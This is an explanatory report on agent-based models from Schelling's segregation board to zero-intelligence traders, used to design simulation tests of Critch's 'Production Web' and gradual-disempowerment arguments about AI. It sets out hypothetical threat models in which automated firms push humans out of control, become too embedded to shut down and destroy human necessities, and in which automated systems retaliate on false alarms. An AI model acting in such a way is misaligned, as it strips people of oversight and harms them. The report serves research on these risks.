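# Agent-Based Models from Schelling Onward as a Test of Agent-Agnostic AI Risk Claims

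## Schelling's segregation model and what an agent-based model is

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many separate agents follow rules and interact. The modeler sets the rules, and the overall pattern results from the interactions. Researchers use such models to study traffic, epidemics, markets and how cities divide by race or income. The best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households with a fairly mild preference for neighbors like themselves sort into nearly separate districts, although no household aims for that. Some writers on AI risk make a similar claim that competition could remove humans from control regardless of which firms or AI systems take part. An agent-based model is one way to check whether such a claim can hold and what it depends on.

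### The board

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) used a grid of 13 rows and 16 columns and two kinds of counters. He had black and white households in mind, though the counters could represent any two recognizable groups. The counters start in random positions, one to a square, with about 30 percent of the squares left empty so that counters can move.

A household's neighborhood is the eight squares around its own (five at the edge of the board, three in a corner). The household calculates what share of its neighbors belong to its own group, ignoring empty squares. Each household has a minimum acceptable share. If the actual share is at least that high, the household stays. Otherwise it is discontented and moves to the nearest empty square where the share would meet its minimum. Households take turns and don't try to guess what the others will do next. As households move,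 some that were content become discontented, and they get a turn too. The run stops when no discontented household can find a suitable square, usually because no household is still discontented. Schelling did not specify what a discontented household does if no suitable square exists. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, considers the most plausible reading to be that it stays where it is.

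In one version of Schelling's model, every household wants at least half of its neighbors to be like itself. In the random starting position, the average share of like neighbors was 53 percent for one group and 46 percent for the other, and 43 of the 138 households were discontented. Once everyone had settled, the averages were about five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of households with no neighbors from the other group had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling started from the same position but moved the households in a different order, the board became even more divided, and two-thirds of households had no neighbors from the other group. The order of moves had a large effect on the map but little effect on its general character.

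The households' demands do not by themselves require segregation. If the two groups alternated like the colors of a chessboard, every household away from the edges would have exactly four like neighbors out of eight, and nobody would move. Many other mixed patterns would also satisfy everyone. The households do not find these patterns, because each one moves to suit itself and changes the mix of neighbors for the households around it.

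### How one household tips

One household's departure can make a neighbor move, even if the neighbor's preferences haven't changed and nobody from the other group has arrived. Suppose a household requires at least one-third of its neighbors to be like itself, and three of its eight neighbors are. Its share is 3/8, or 37.5 percent, so it stays. If one of those three leaves and the square stays empty, the household has two like neighbors out of seven, or 28.6 percent, so it moves.

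The departing neighbor can also cause a household near its new square to move. Suppose a household of the other group lives there with two like neighbors out of six, exactly one-third. When the newcomer takes an empty square beside it, the share falls to two out of seven, and that household moves too. Moves cascade because each one can change the share for up to eight households around the old square and up to eight more around the new one. Some of these households benefit, since a departure raises the share of like neighbors for those of the other group, and an arrival raises it for those of the same group. Each move therefore makes a spot more comfortable for one group and less comfortable for the other, so the households become sorted by group when they might otherwise have kept moving back and forth. Zhang (2004), who analyzed the model mathematically, describes it as a dynamical system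 with feedback, in which one person's move has side effects that lead others to move.

The amount of segregation depends heavily, but not proportionally, on the share of like neighbors that households demand. With groups of equal size, Schelling found fewer than 1.5 like neighbors for every opposite one when the demand was about one-third, and more than four when it was one-half. Most of the rise came as the demand increased from 35 to 50 percent. He gave three reasons, which compound. A higher demand makes more households discontented at the start, sends each mover into a denser cluster of its own kind, and makes each move more likely to dislodge someone who had been content. Gilbert (2002), in *Varieties of emergence*, puts the threshold for clustering slightly lower, at any demand much above 30 percent.

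The model tips at a demand of roughly one-third, but the exact figure depends partly on rounding, because neighbors come in whole numbers. A household with eight neighbors can have two like itself (25 percent) or three (37.5 percent), so demands of 26 percent and 37 percent both require three. Schelling's own "one-third" runs rounded generously, requiring one like neighbor out of four or fewer and two out of five or more. By that rule, the household in the example above, left with two out of seven, would have stayed. The tipping point also shifts with the size of the neighborhood and with whether contented households sometimes move for other reasons. In all these variants, somewhere in the low-to-middle range of demands, a small change in what individuals require makes a large change in the map.

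"Segregation" needs a measure, and the choice is less innocent than it looks. Schelling mostly used the average share of like neighbors. Its baseline is one-half only when the groups are equal. In Gilbert's version 70 percent of the agents are green and 30 percent red, so a random board already gives the average agent 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent like neighbors; after the moves the figure is between 75 and 80 percent. Students of real cities more often use the index of dissimilarity, which compares how two groups spread over fixed districts:

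D = ½ Σ |aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of each group in district i, and A and B are the citywide totals. D is 0 when every district has the same mix as the city and 1 when no district contains both groups. If two districts split one group 80–20 and the other 20–80, D is 0.6, so 60 percent of either group would have to change districts to give both districts the city's mix.

One measure can show strong segregation where the other shows none. Schelling noted that one of his segregated boards had the same neighbor count as a pattern of alternating solid blocks, each seven squares by seven. About 81 percent of neighbors are alike in such a pattern. But if the district lines enclose areas of 14 by 14 squares, each district holds two blocks of each group, so D is zero.

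### Agents, rules, structure, emergence

The rest of this report uses four terms from this example. An *agent* is a unit in the model that makes decisions, such as a household here or a firm or an AI system in other models. An agent's *rule* is what it does given what it can observe, so the required share and the choice of where to move are part of the rule. *Structure* is everything in the model except the agents' decision rules, including payoffs, who meets whom, what each agent can see and who is eliminated. On Schelling's board, it includes the grid, the empty squares, the eight-square neighborhood and the order of turns, and no household is eliminated. *Emergence* is when the agents' interaction produces an overall pattern that no agent's rule mentions, as when districts form on Schelling's board even though no household's rule refers to them.

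An emergent pattern can outlast the agents that produced it. Gilbert reran Schelling's model, replacing a random 5 percent of the agents at every step with new ones of random color. After about 20 steps most of the original agents were gone, but the clusters remained. The new agents all followed the same rule as the ones they replaced, so the result suggests that a process can continue when the individuals change, but it doesn't test whether the process would continue if their way of deciding changed too.

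Segregation persists under some changes to how the agents decide, but not all. In one of Schelling's variants, each household wants three neighbors like itself in the eight surrounding squares and does not care whether the other five are empty or hold the other group. The result, just over 75 percent like neighbors, is about as segregated as when everyone insists on not being outnumbered. Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2010), in *Segregation That No One Seeks*, gave their agents a preference for being in the minority. The agents still tended to segregate, provided they cared about the makeup of a wider area. But when Schelling put an upper as well as a lower limit on the share of like neighbors, the clusters disappeared. A minority could form lines instead, and patches of empty squares opened up that neither group would enter. A sufficiently low demand for like neighbors also leaves the board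 mixed. The outcome is therefore robust to changing who the agents are, but only to some changes in their decision rule, and finding out which ones requires running the model or constructing a proof.

### Micromotives and macrobehavior

Schelling's 1978 book, *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, supplied the terms for the general subject. Micromotives are what individuals want, and macrobehavior is the collective pattern their choices produce. Segregation takes up only part of the book. Another chapter, first published as the article *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973), uses no map.

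Professional hockey players at the time mostly skated without helmets, even after a stick blow to the head badly injured Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Yet in secret ballots they almost always favored a rule requiring helmets, according to a column on the book in the Taipei Times (2005). In the column's explanation, a player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which improves his team's chances, so he accepts some extra danger. When the other players do the same, the advantage cancels out and they all still face the extra danger.

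Schelling analyzed situations of this type as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In an invented example with 20 players, a bareheaded player gets a payoff of r, the number of *other* players wearing helmets, and a helmeted player gets r − 4. Whatever the others do, a player gains 4 by taking the helmet off, so everyone takes it off and gets 0. If they had all kept their helmets on, each would have received 19 − 4 = 15. Schelling drew attention to a number he called k, the size of the smallest group that would gain by wearing helmets even if nobody else did. Here k is 6, since six wearers get 5 − 4 = 1 apiece. Such a group is hard to keep together because the fourteen free riders get 6 apiece.

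The article also quotes a player whose reasons were different. He thought it foolish to play without a helmet but didn't wear one "because the other guys don't", and he said nobody would mind if the league imposed a rule. That sounds more like a convention than a dilemma. If most players felt as he did, the league could get everyone to switch once and would not have to police the rule, but if playing without a helmet gave players an edge, they would be tempted every season and the league would have to keep enforcing it. The same macrobehavior can therefore result from micromotives that call for quite different remedies. In either case, people might wish to be compelled to do something they would not do on their own, as Schelling told Steelman (2005) in *Thomas Schelling*.

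Klein (1997), in *Convention, Social Order, and the Two Coordinations*, finds two themes in the 1978 book: a pattern may emerge without anyone designing it, and the people who generated it sometimes find it unsatisfactory. Unlike the helmet example, the checkerboard, taken strictly, establishes only the first. No household intends segregation, but by the model's own rule every household on the final board is content, since one that wants at least a third of its neighbors to be like itself has no complaint when nine-tenths are. An online notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), praises the model for showing how individual actions can lead to outcomes "which nobody wants", though it denies that the model has anything to do with how American segregation came about. Showing that nobody wants the outcome requires a further assumption about what the households would have preferred.

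Schelling's *Models of Segregation* (1969) presents an earlier, simpler version of the model, in which 70 households live along a line and each wants half of its eight nearest neighbors to be like itself. They end up in six solid clusters averaging twelve members, although clusters of five would have satisfied everyone. Thirty households have no neighbor of the other type within four houses. Schelling also considers households that like mixed surroundings and treat one-half as the limit of what they will tolerate. The moves and clusters are the same, so those thirty end up in surroundings none of them wanted. The minority-seeking agents of Muldoon and colleagues are in the same position, as are the hockey players who vote for a helmet rule but skate without helmets.

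A pattern's stability doesn't show whether anyone likes it. Thomas C. Schelling remarked in his 1978 book that a hanged man's body is in equilibrium once it stops swinging, but that nobody would conclude the man is all right.

### Sakoda, Schelling and after

James Sakoda, a social psychologist, put two groups on a checkerboard before Schelling did. He included an early version of the model in his 1949 doctoral dissertation at the University of California. He published the developed form in 1971 in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*, and Schelling's article appeared in the second issue.

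Sakoda's model is more general than Schelling's, which Hegselmann shows is, in a qualified sense, a special case of it. In Sakoda's model, each group has a positive, neutral or negative attitude toward its own members, and likewise toward the other group. Each piece scores the positions within reach by adding up its attitudes toward everyone on the board, with nearer pieces counting for more, and moves to the best one. Sakoda also found that pieces with a negative attitude toward the other group and a neutral one toward their own end up in about the same clusters as pieces with the attitudes he labeled "segregation", although the clusters form differently.

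Hegselmann counts two citations of Sakoda's article in the ten years after publication, while Schelling's became the most cited in the journal's history. He finds no misconduct behind this, and in the 1960s and 1970s computational social scientists knew Sakoda rather than Schelling. Hegselmann's explanation is partly technical. Sakoda's sums over the whole board required a computer and a way to display the result, which few researchers then had, whereas Schelling's readers needed only a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and about ten minutes. He attributes the rest to the Matthew effect, in which eminent scientists receive a disproportionate share of the credit for comparable work. Schelling was already a prominent strategist, and he was writing on a pressing political issue. Schelling later said that he learned only after twenty-five years that he had been "some kind of pioneer".

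In *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented Sugarscape, a computer-simulated landscape where sugar grows unevenly. Agents differ in how far they can see and how fast they burn sugar. Each one moves to the richest free spot in view and collects the sugar there, and an agent that runs out dies. These few rules produced a very unequal distribution of wealth. They also changed the makeup of the population, which stays fixed in Schelling's model, because some kinds of agents survived longer than others.

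Economists took up the approach under the name agent-based computational economics. A retrospective on Schelling, VoxEU's *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive* (2017), suggests that such innovations in method may matter more than his particular findings. A conventional model typically solves for the prices at which everyone's plans are compatible. Agent-based economists instead write rules for many individual firms, workers and traders, then run a simulation to see whether their plans ever become compatible. In many of these simulated economies, a firm that cannot cover its costs goes bankrupt and a new one takes its place, so competition determines both which rules remain in use and what the agents who follow them earn.

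## The AI risk claim, stated so that a model could test it

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) argued that competition between firms could take control of the economy away from humans, and eventually kill them, with no single person, company or AI system as the cause. He defined a RAAP as a process among many agents that tends to run its course no matter which of them carry out its steps.

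Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the walk is robust. Different people may lead and choose the route at different times, so the walk is also agent-agnostic. Critch adds that if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of going.

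### The Production Web

Critch tells his main story, the Production Web, in three slow versions. In version 1a, technology companies sell software that analyzes a firm's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. Firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, trade more and more with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software, and within a few years most of these companies have no human workers. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so the companies are hard to challenge under antitrust rules based on consumer welfare. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human interests, they depend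 on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In version 1b, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. Version 1c changes what the banks and governments do. In 1a, the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. In 1c, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and their economies boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. All three versions end in extinction.

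Critch attributes the common ending to a control loop, a feedback that pushes a system back on course, as a thermostat does for a room. Here the loop is competitive pressure, which favors faster ways of producing things and eliminates slower ones, including production by humans. The ending is the same whether managers or engineers are automated first, and whether banks automate or give way to automated rivals. Critch suggests that someone who finds the loop can predict the general direction without knowing the details.

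The three versions change the order of the steps and who performs them, but in all three, firms adopt whatever makes them more productive, an assumption that critics dispute. Critch's other pair of stories is about an accidental war. In one, an automated system retaliates against a false alarm, and in the other, human officials do. But the officials have public instructions to retaliate, so they follow the same rule as the machine. Gilbert's rerun of the segregation model had the same limit, since the new households behaved just like the old ones.

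Critch offers two explanations for an ending like that of the Production Web, and considers them compatible. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents contributed and none was primarily responsible, which suggests making sure that all the agents strongly prefer not to marginalize humans. The agent-agnostic explanation is that pressure to produce gradually shut humans out, which suggests reducing that pressure and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch calls both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary", but expects that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies would not be enough.

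He also complained that few people doing technical work on extinction risk did technical work on group processes, and he pointed them to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Soto (2024) likewise asked for experiments that approximate the deployment of many AI systems across a society, in *The need for multi-agent experiments*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* calls for proposals to build environments where populations of advanced AI agents interact over long periods, with realistic tools and economic constraints. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, however, argues that toy experiments with current language models cannot give robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world, and recommends studying the agents' properties instead.

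### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people. Companies need workers, whose wages become consumer demand, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. The paper argues that this second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. It compares an AI-supported government to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

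As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people, both ties weaken. Decision-makers who resist the pressure to use fewer humans eventually lose their place to those who don't. Trouble in one part of society also spreads to the others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. None of this requires an AI system to scheme, and each one may be doing what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this, and that the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible.

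A model of competing firms can test only part of this claim. Raymond D, who co-wrote the paper, says in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025) that some readers thought the paper was mainly about competition. He argues that society already contains patterns that tend to expand their own influence, and that these can spread without competitive pressure. He worries that people who reduce the problem to competition will think that dealing with competition solves it.

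### Five claims in one

The competitive part of the argument contains at least five claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

- **No intent:** no participant is aiming at the result.
- **Recovery:** if someone removes or changes one agent, the process returns to its course.
- **Substitution:** replacing the agents with a different kind leaves the result unchanged.
- **Direction:** the process moves toward less human control.
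- **Leverage:** changing the structure works better than changing single agents.

This breakdown is an interpretation of Critch's argument. His essay offers stories and reasoning but no experiment. He says only that such processes are "not particularly sensitive" to which agents do what, which is weaker than saying that the agents make no difference.

One simple model, an industry of 100 simulated firms, can illustrate all five. In each round, every firm chooses how many of its decisions to leave to humans, who are slower and cost more than software. A firm that runs out of money closes, and a copy of a surviving firm replaces it. If human control falls round after round because the firms that try to preserve it do worse than their competitors, the industry shows competitive drift.

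**No intent** is easy to check when the modeler has written the rules, since anyone can see whether they mention the level of human control across the industry. Language models have no such list of rules, but an experimenter could ask each one privately, before the simulation starts, which final state it would choose for the industry, much as the hockey players voted on helmets by secret ballot. The experimenter could then remove any agents that chose low human control and run the simulation again. If the drift stops, those agents were driving it. The ballot would also show whether the agents dislike the outcome, which a lack of intent alone does not.

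To test **recovery**, the experimenter compares pairs of runs that start from the same position. In one run of each pair, the experimenter bans a single firm from using AI for ten rounds. The process has recovered if human control across the industry returns to its level in the undisturbed run. Small differences can grow by chance, so the test requires many pairs. The experimenter can also close one firm outright. To find how many holdouts it takes to stop the drift, the experimenter can make the ban permanent and extend it to 5 firms, then 20, then 50.

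The restaurant walk shows why recovery and substitution need separate tests. The group recovers when one walker wanders off, but if people who have already eaten replace all the walkers, the group may not go to the restaurant.

### The substitution test

The substitution test replaces the agents while keeping the structure fixed, to see whether the outcome changes. The replacements must decide differently from the originals. Testing several structures also helps. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that five of six language models began trading private favors only when the role of manager came with pay, so an experiment with only unpaid managers would not have shown the behavior.

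The full design runs every kind of agent in every structure, several times each. For run k with structure i and agent kind j, the outcome is

Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + Sᵢ + Aⱼ + (SA)ᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall average, Sᵢ is the effect of the structure, and Aⱼ is the effect of the kind of agent. The interaction, (SA)ᵢⱼ, is whatever a particular combination adds beyond those two effects, and eᵢⱼₖ is the chance difference between runs. With a structures, b kinds of agent and n runs of each combination, the total variation splits into four sums of squares:

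- Structure: bn Σᵢ (Ȳᵢ − Ȳ)²
- Agents: an Σⱼ (Ȳⱼ − Ȳ)²
- Interaction: n Σᵢⱼ (Ȳᵢⱼ − Ȳᵢ − Ȳⱼ + Ȳ)²
- Chance: Σᵢⱼₖ (Yᵢⱼₖ − Ȳᵢⱼ)²

Ȳ is the average of all runs, Ȳᵢ the average for one structure, Ȳⱼ the average for one kind of agent, and Ȳᵢⱼ the average for one combination. Dividing each sum by the total gives its share of the variation.

The numbers in the following table are invented. They stand for the percentage of decisions that humans still control after 100 rounds.

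| Structure (invented data) | Firms that maximize profit | Firms that copy the leader | Firms that prefer human managers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that fall behind close | 10 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Firms that fall behind earn less but survive | 20 | 44 | 80 | 48 |
| The law requires human sign-off | 84 | 90 | 96 | 90 |
| Average | 38 | 48 | 64 | 50 |

If we ignore chance differences between runs, the sum of squares for structure is 3 × [(12 − 50)² + (48 − 50)² + (90 − 50)²] = 9,144, out of a total of 11,064. Structure therefore accounts for 83 percent of the variation, the kind of agent for 9 percent, and the interaction between them for 8 percent.

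That is weaker support for the agent-agnostic view than it looks, because in the middle row, where firms that fall behind can survive, human control ends up at 20 percent with one kind of firm and 80 percent with another. Replacing the agents makes little difference only where competition is harshest or where the law settles the matter. How much the agents matter in the real economy depends on which row it most resembles, and we can't tell that from the 83 percent.

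The shares also depend on which structures the experimenter includes. Without the bottom row, the share for structure drops from 83 to 51 percent, even though the firms are the same. Agents then account for 29 percent and the interaction for 19. Since Critch says that structure makes these processes more or less likely, a fair test of his claim starts with the differences between agents within each competitive structure, and only then turns to the overall shares.

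Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, used this kind of design, with four language models trading under five sets of market rules. The outcome was the share of the possible gains from trade that they achieved, which is not a measure of human control. The same calculation on the published averages gives 32 percent for the rules, 22 percent for the model and 46 percent for the interaction. Gemini achieved 100 percent of the possible gains when buyers and sellers submitted sealed bids, and 35 percent when they arrived one at a time and could accept a standing offer. Claude Sonnet did better under the second set of rules, with 81 percent compared with 64 percent under sealed bids. When the interaction is that large, it is misleading to say that either the structure or the agents alone decide the outcome.

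The outcome measure also has to leave room for scores to differ between structures. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, scored simulated governments for corruption, and one model reached 100 percent on all three measures under all three forms of government. In a table full of such results, the identical scores would reflect the scale's upper limit but could be mistaken for evidence that structure doesn't matter.

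### What counts as human control

Critch describes his stories as moving from less automation to more "and correspondingly" from more human control to less. A simulation that records only how much firms automate assumes the loss of control instead of measuring it. But an owner who lets software set prices, checks the results and sometimes switches it off has delegated a task and kept control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, similarly holds that deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself. A simulation that counts only formal powers could miss a real loss of control, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people could keep their formal authority after losing any effective influence.

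*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report, proposes three measures based on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power without any one of its members. The measures are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition (how many members are humans and how many are AI systems).

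In a committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. There are ten such coalitions, all of them entirely human. If AI systems take over two seats, only one all-human coalition remains. If they take over a third, no coalition is all human and one is all AI, so the humans can no longer settle anything without an AI's vote. The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same throughout, so the shift is visible only in their composition.

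Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. Humans can lose their role in decisions, AI systems can gain one, as on the committee, or AI systems can control the agenda by shaping which options reach the humans. Agenda control is the hardest to detect. Suppose the five committee members are all human, but software picks which two of twenty proposals they see. If a researcher counts coalitions only for the final vote, all ten look entirely human. A simulation therefore has to record the eighteen rejected proposals too, and test whether the humans could have chosen one of them. It could also record three of the signs that Boudreaux suggests tracking over time in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026): how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI has authority over.

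The RAND model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A small group of humans with total power would fit that description too, so whether the end state is a loss of human control depends on who is in the coalition. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to recover control once they lose it: the AI systems would have to agree to hand it back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. In the simulated industry, the experimenter could remove the competitive pressure at the end of a run and see whether human control rises again. If it does, the drift was real but reversible, a milder outcome than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

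### Comparing the remedies

Testing the leverage claim requires comparing remedies of equal cost. With the same budget, an experimenter could pay some of the 100 firms to keep human managers, or fund a rule that lets slower firms survive. The better remedy is the one that preserves more human control. Without a common budget, the comparison means little, because a rule that binds all 100 firms will usually achieve more than a change to one of them.

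Even if structure accounts for most of the variation in the substitution test, it might be so hard to change that persuading firms one by one works better. Critch also doesn't specify how much change is needed, and says more work is needed to determine what level of competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry.

The firms must also be able to evade the rule. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and in version 1c of the Production Web, companies move to countries with looser regulation. A fair model would therefore include several countries, let firms move between them, and deduct the cost of enforcement from the structural remedy's budget. If every simulated firm obeys automatically, the modeler has assumed much of the advantage the experiment was supposed to measure.

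## The case that competition decides the outcome whoever takes part

Critch's claim would be easier to believe if we knew of a competitive process that gives the same result with almost anyone taking part, and economists have an example that comes close. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that picked prices at random. The market still captured nearly all the available gains from trade.

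### Traders who bid at random

The market was a double auction, the format that many stock exchanges use. Buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Each buyer knows privately what a unit is worth to it, and each seller knows its own cost. Economists measure the efficiency of such a market by dividing the traders' total profit by the largest total possible.

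Efficiency can be low even when nobody loses money. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example with five buyers, who value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers, whose units cost them 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The total gain is largest, at 15, when the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 1, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 3, and the buyer at 6 with the seller at 5, leaving the other units unsold. But if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down the list, all five trades are profitable and the total gain is 5, a third of the maximum.

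Gode and Sunder used six buyer programs and six seller programs. In one version, the programs drew every price at random between 0 and 200, even if the trade would lose money. In the other, a buyer drew a price between 0 and the unit's value to it, and a seller drew one between its cost and 200. Neither version had any memory or ability to learn. The survey *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) gives average efficiencies of 78.3 percent for the unconstrained programs, 98.7 percent for those that avoided losses, and 97.6 percent for human traders in the same market. Sunder found these results so hard to believe that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug, as he recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023).

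The auction's rules, rather than the traders, sort buyers by value and sellers by cost. A buyer who values a unit at 10 draws its bid from a wider range than one who values it at 4, so it more often has the highest bid, and only the highest bid can lead to a trade. Low-cost sellers likewise more often have the lowest ask. The most valuable trades therefore tend to happen early, and those units leave the market.

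Getting many tries also helps the traders. In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade cancelled all unaccepted bids and asks, so the programs drew new prices. Gode and Sunder mentioned this rule as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, simulated 200 loss-avoiding random traders with and without it. Average efficiency was 91.0 percent when each trade cleared the order book, and 49.7 percent when old orders stayed on it and each trader had only one chance to name a price. The traders were the same in both cases, so this large difference came from the market's rules.

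Whether the agents matter depends on whether the no-loss rule comes from the market or from the traders. Gode and Sunder treated it as discipline that the market imposes, since traders who lose money can't settle their accounts. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that no auctioneer could enforce it. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but doesn't know what the goods are worth to her, and finding out would take interrogations and searches. They conclude that the rule describes how the traders behave. Tubaro also argues that these traders have more than zero intelligence. Sunder now calls the rule a form of individual rationality, but one so weak that it is hard to distinguish from the constraints the market sets.

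If the rule against trading at a loss counts as part of the agents, Gode and Sunder compared three kinds of trader: people, random programs that avoided losses, and random programs that did not. Replacing people with the loss-avoiding programs changed efficiency by about one percentage point. Removing the rule then lowered efficiency by twenty points. Efficiency therefore depended little on the traders' memory, learning or ambition, but it did depend on whether they avoided losses.

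The objection is weaker for Critch's firms than for traders. An auctioneer can't see a buyer's private valuation, but a firm's losses show up in its bank account, and bankruptcy removes firms that keep losing money. Bankruptcy could therefore supply the discipline that Gode and Sunder had to write into their programs. But a firm that covers its costs could still keep its human managers even if software would earn it more, unless competition is so tight that only the cheapest method breaks even.

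Prices give the view less support than efficiency does. Gode and Sunder reported that prices came close to the theoretical equilibrium, the price at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that this result depended on the markets Gode and Sunder had chosen. When the supply and demand curves are not roughly mirror images, the average price among random traders differs from the equilibrium by an amount predictable from probability theory.

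To see why, take an extreme case in which every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to 50. But sellers who choose their prices at random ask anything from 50 to 200, so nearly every trade happens above the equilibrium price. Efficiency can still be perfect, because the total gain is the same whichever of the identical sellers makes the sale. The sellers keep gains that would have gone to the buyers if the sellers had undercut one another.

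Cliff and Bruten had traders adjust their profit margins with a simple learning rule, which brought prices much closer to those of human traders. Even in markets that suit random traders, their prices fluctuate more than people's. Gjerstad and Shachat put the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period at 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 in a model where traders learn which offers others are likely to accept.

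Random traders do worse still when a market requires planning. Miller (2002), in *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, put them in a two-season market where buyers could stock up in the first season for the second, when demand was higher. The equilibrium price was $1.70 in both seasons. Human traders in an earlier experiment had learned to carry over about the right number of units, and their efficiency was between 95 and 100 percent after the first round. The random traders bought far too much in the first season, at prices around $2.00, and the price fell to about $1.34 in the second. They made this mistake every time, and their efficiency averaged 87.7 percent.

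Sunder summarized in 2023 that some market outcomes are robust to the traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it. In a simple auction, the total gains are robust, but the price, which determines how buyers and sellers divide those gains, is often sensitive. Human control over an economy concerns who decides and who benefits, so it resembles the price more than the total gains. Even if an economy produced the same amount whoever ran it, people could have much more or much less say depending on what its firms were like.

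### Segregation among agents who want to mix

Random traders have almost no preferences for a structure to override. Pancs and Vriend (2007), in *Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited*, tested the opposite case, where everyone's preferences run directly against the outcome. Schelling's households were content with any neighborhood that had enough of their own kind, but these agents all prefer an exactly half-and-half neighborhood to any other. When each one moves to the best place available, the population can still end up segregated.

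This happens partly because a perfect mix is fragile. An agent with four like neighbors out of eight has exactly the mix it prefers. If any one of the eight leaves and the square stays empty, the agent's share of like neighbors becomes three-sevenths or four-sevenths, and it may have a reason to move. Its move then changes the shares of other agents, who may move in turn, as on Schelling's board. Once large clusters have formed, half-and-half neighborhoods exist mainly along the borders, which don't have room for every agent.

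Pancs and Vriend draw the policy lesson that promoting openness and tolerance may not produce integration. That lesson would also cast doubt on one of the two remedies Critch discusses, which is ensuring that all agents strongly prefer not to marginalize humans. If preferences shared by every agent can fail to produce integration on a checkerboard, they can presumably fail to protect humans in an economy.

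Each agent wanted a mixed neighborhood for itself, but none cared about the mix of the city as a whole or would give up a better square to protect it. The equivalent firm would want human managers in its own offices and be indifferent to how its decisions affected other firms' offices. Pancs and Vriend changed the agents' preferences but still had them move wherever those preferences were best met, so their result holds for one large family of agents. The model also lacks the kind of competition that matters for the Production Web, because no agent can go out of business.

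### Laboratories selected for output

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, built a model in which agents do go out of business. Its agents are research laboratories that test hypotheses and publish positive results. A laboratory can put more or less effort into avoiding errors. With effort e, and a probability W of detecting an effect that is really there, its chance of reporting an effect that is not there is

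α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Effort also takes time. In each round, a laboratory with effort e starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, so laboratories that put in more effort complete fewer studies.

An example shows the pressure this creates. If W = 0.8 and one hypothesis in ten is true, a careful laboratory with an effort of 75 has a false-positive rate of 5 percent. In 100 rounds it completes about 62 studies and publishes about five true findings and three false ones. A careless laboratory with an effort of 1 has a false-positive rate of 67 percent. In the same 100 rounds it completes 100 studies and publishes eight true findings and sixty false ones. The careless laboratory therefore has almost nine times as many publications, although 88 percent of them are wrong.

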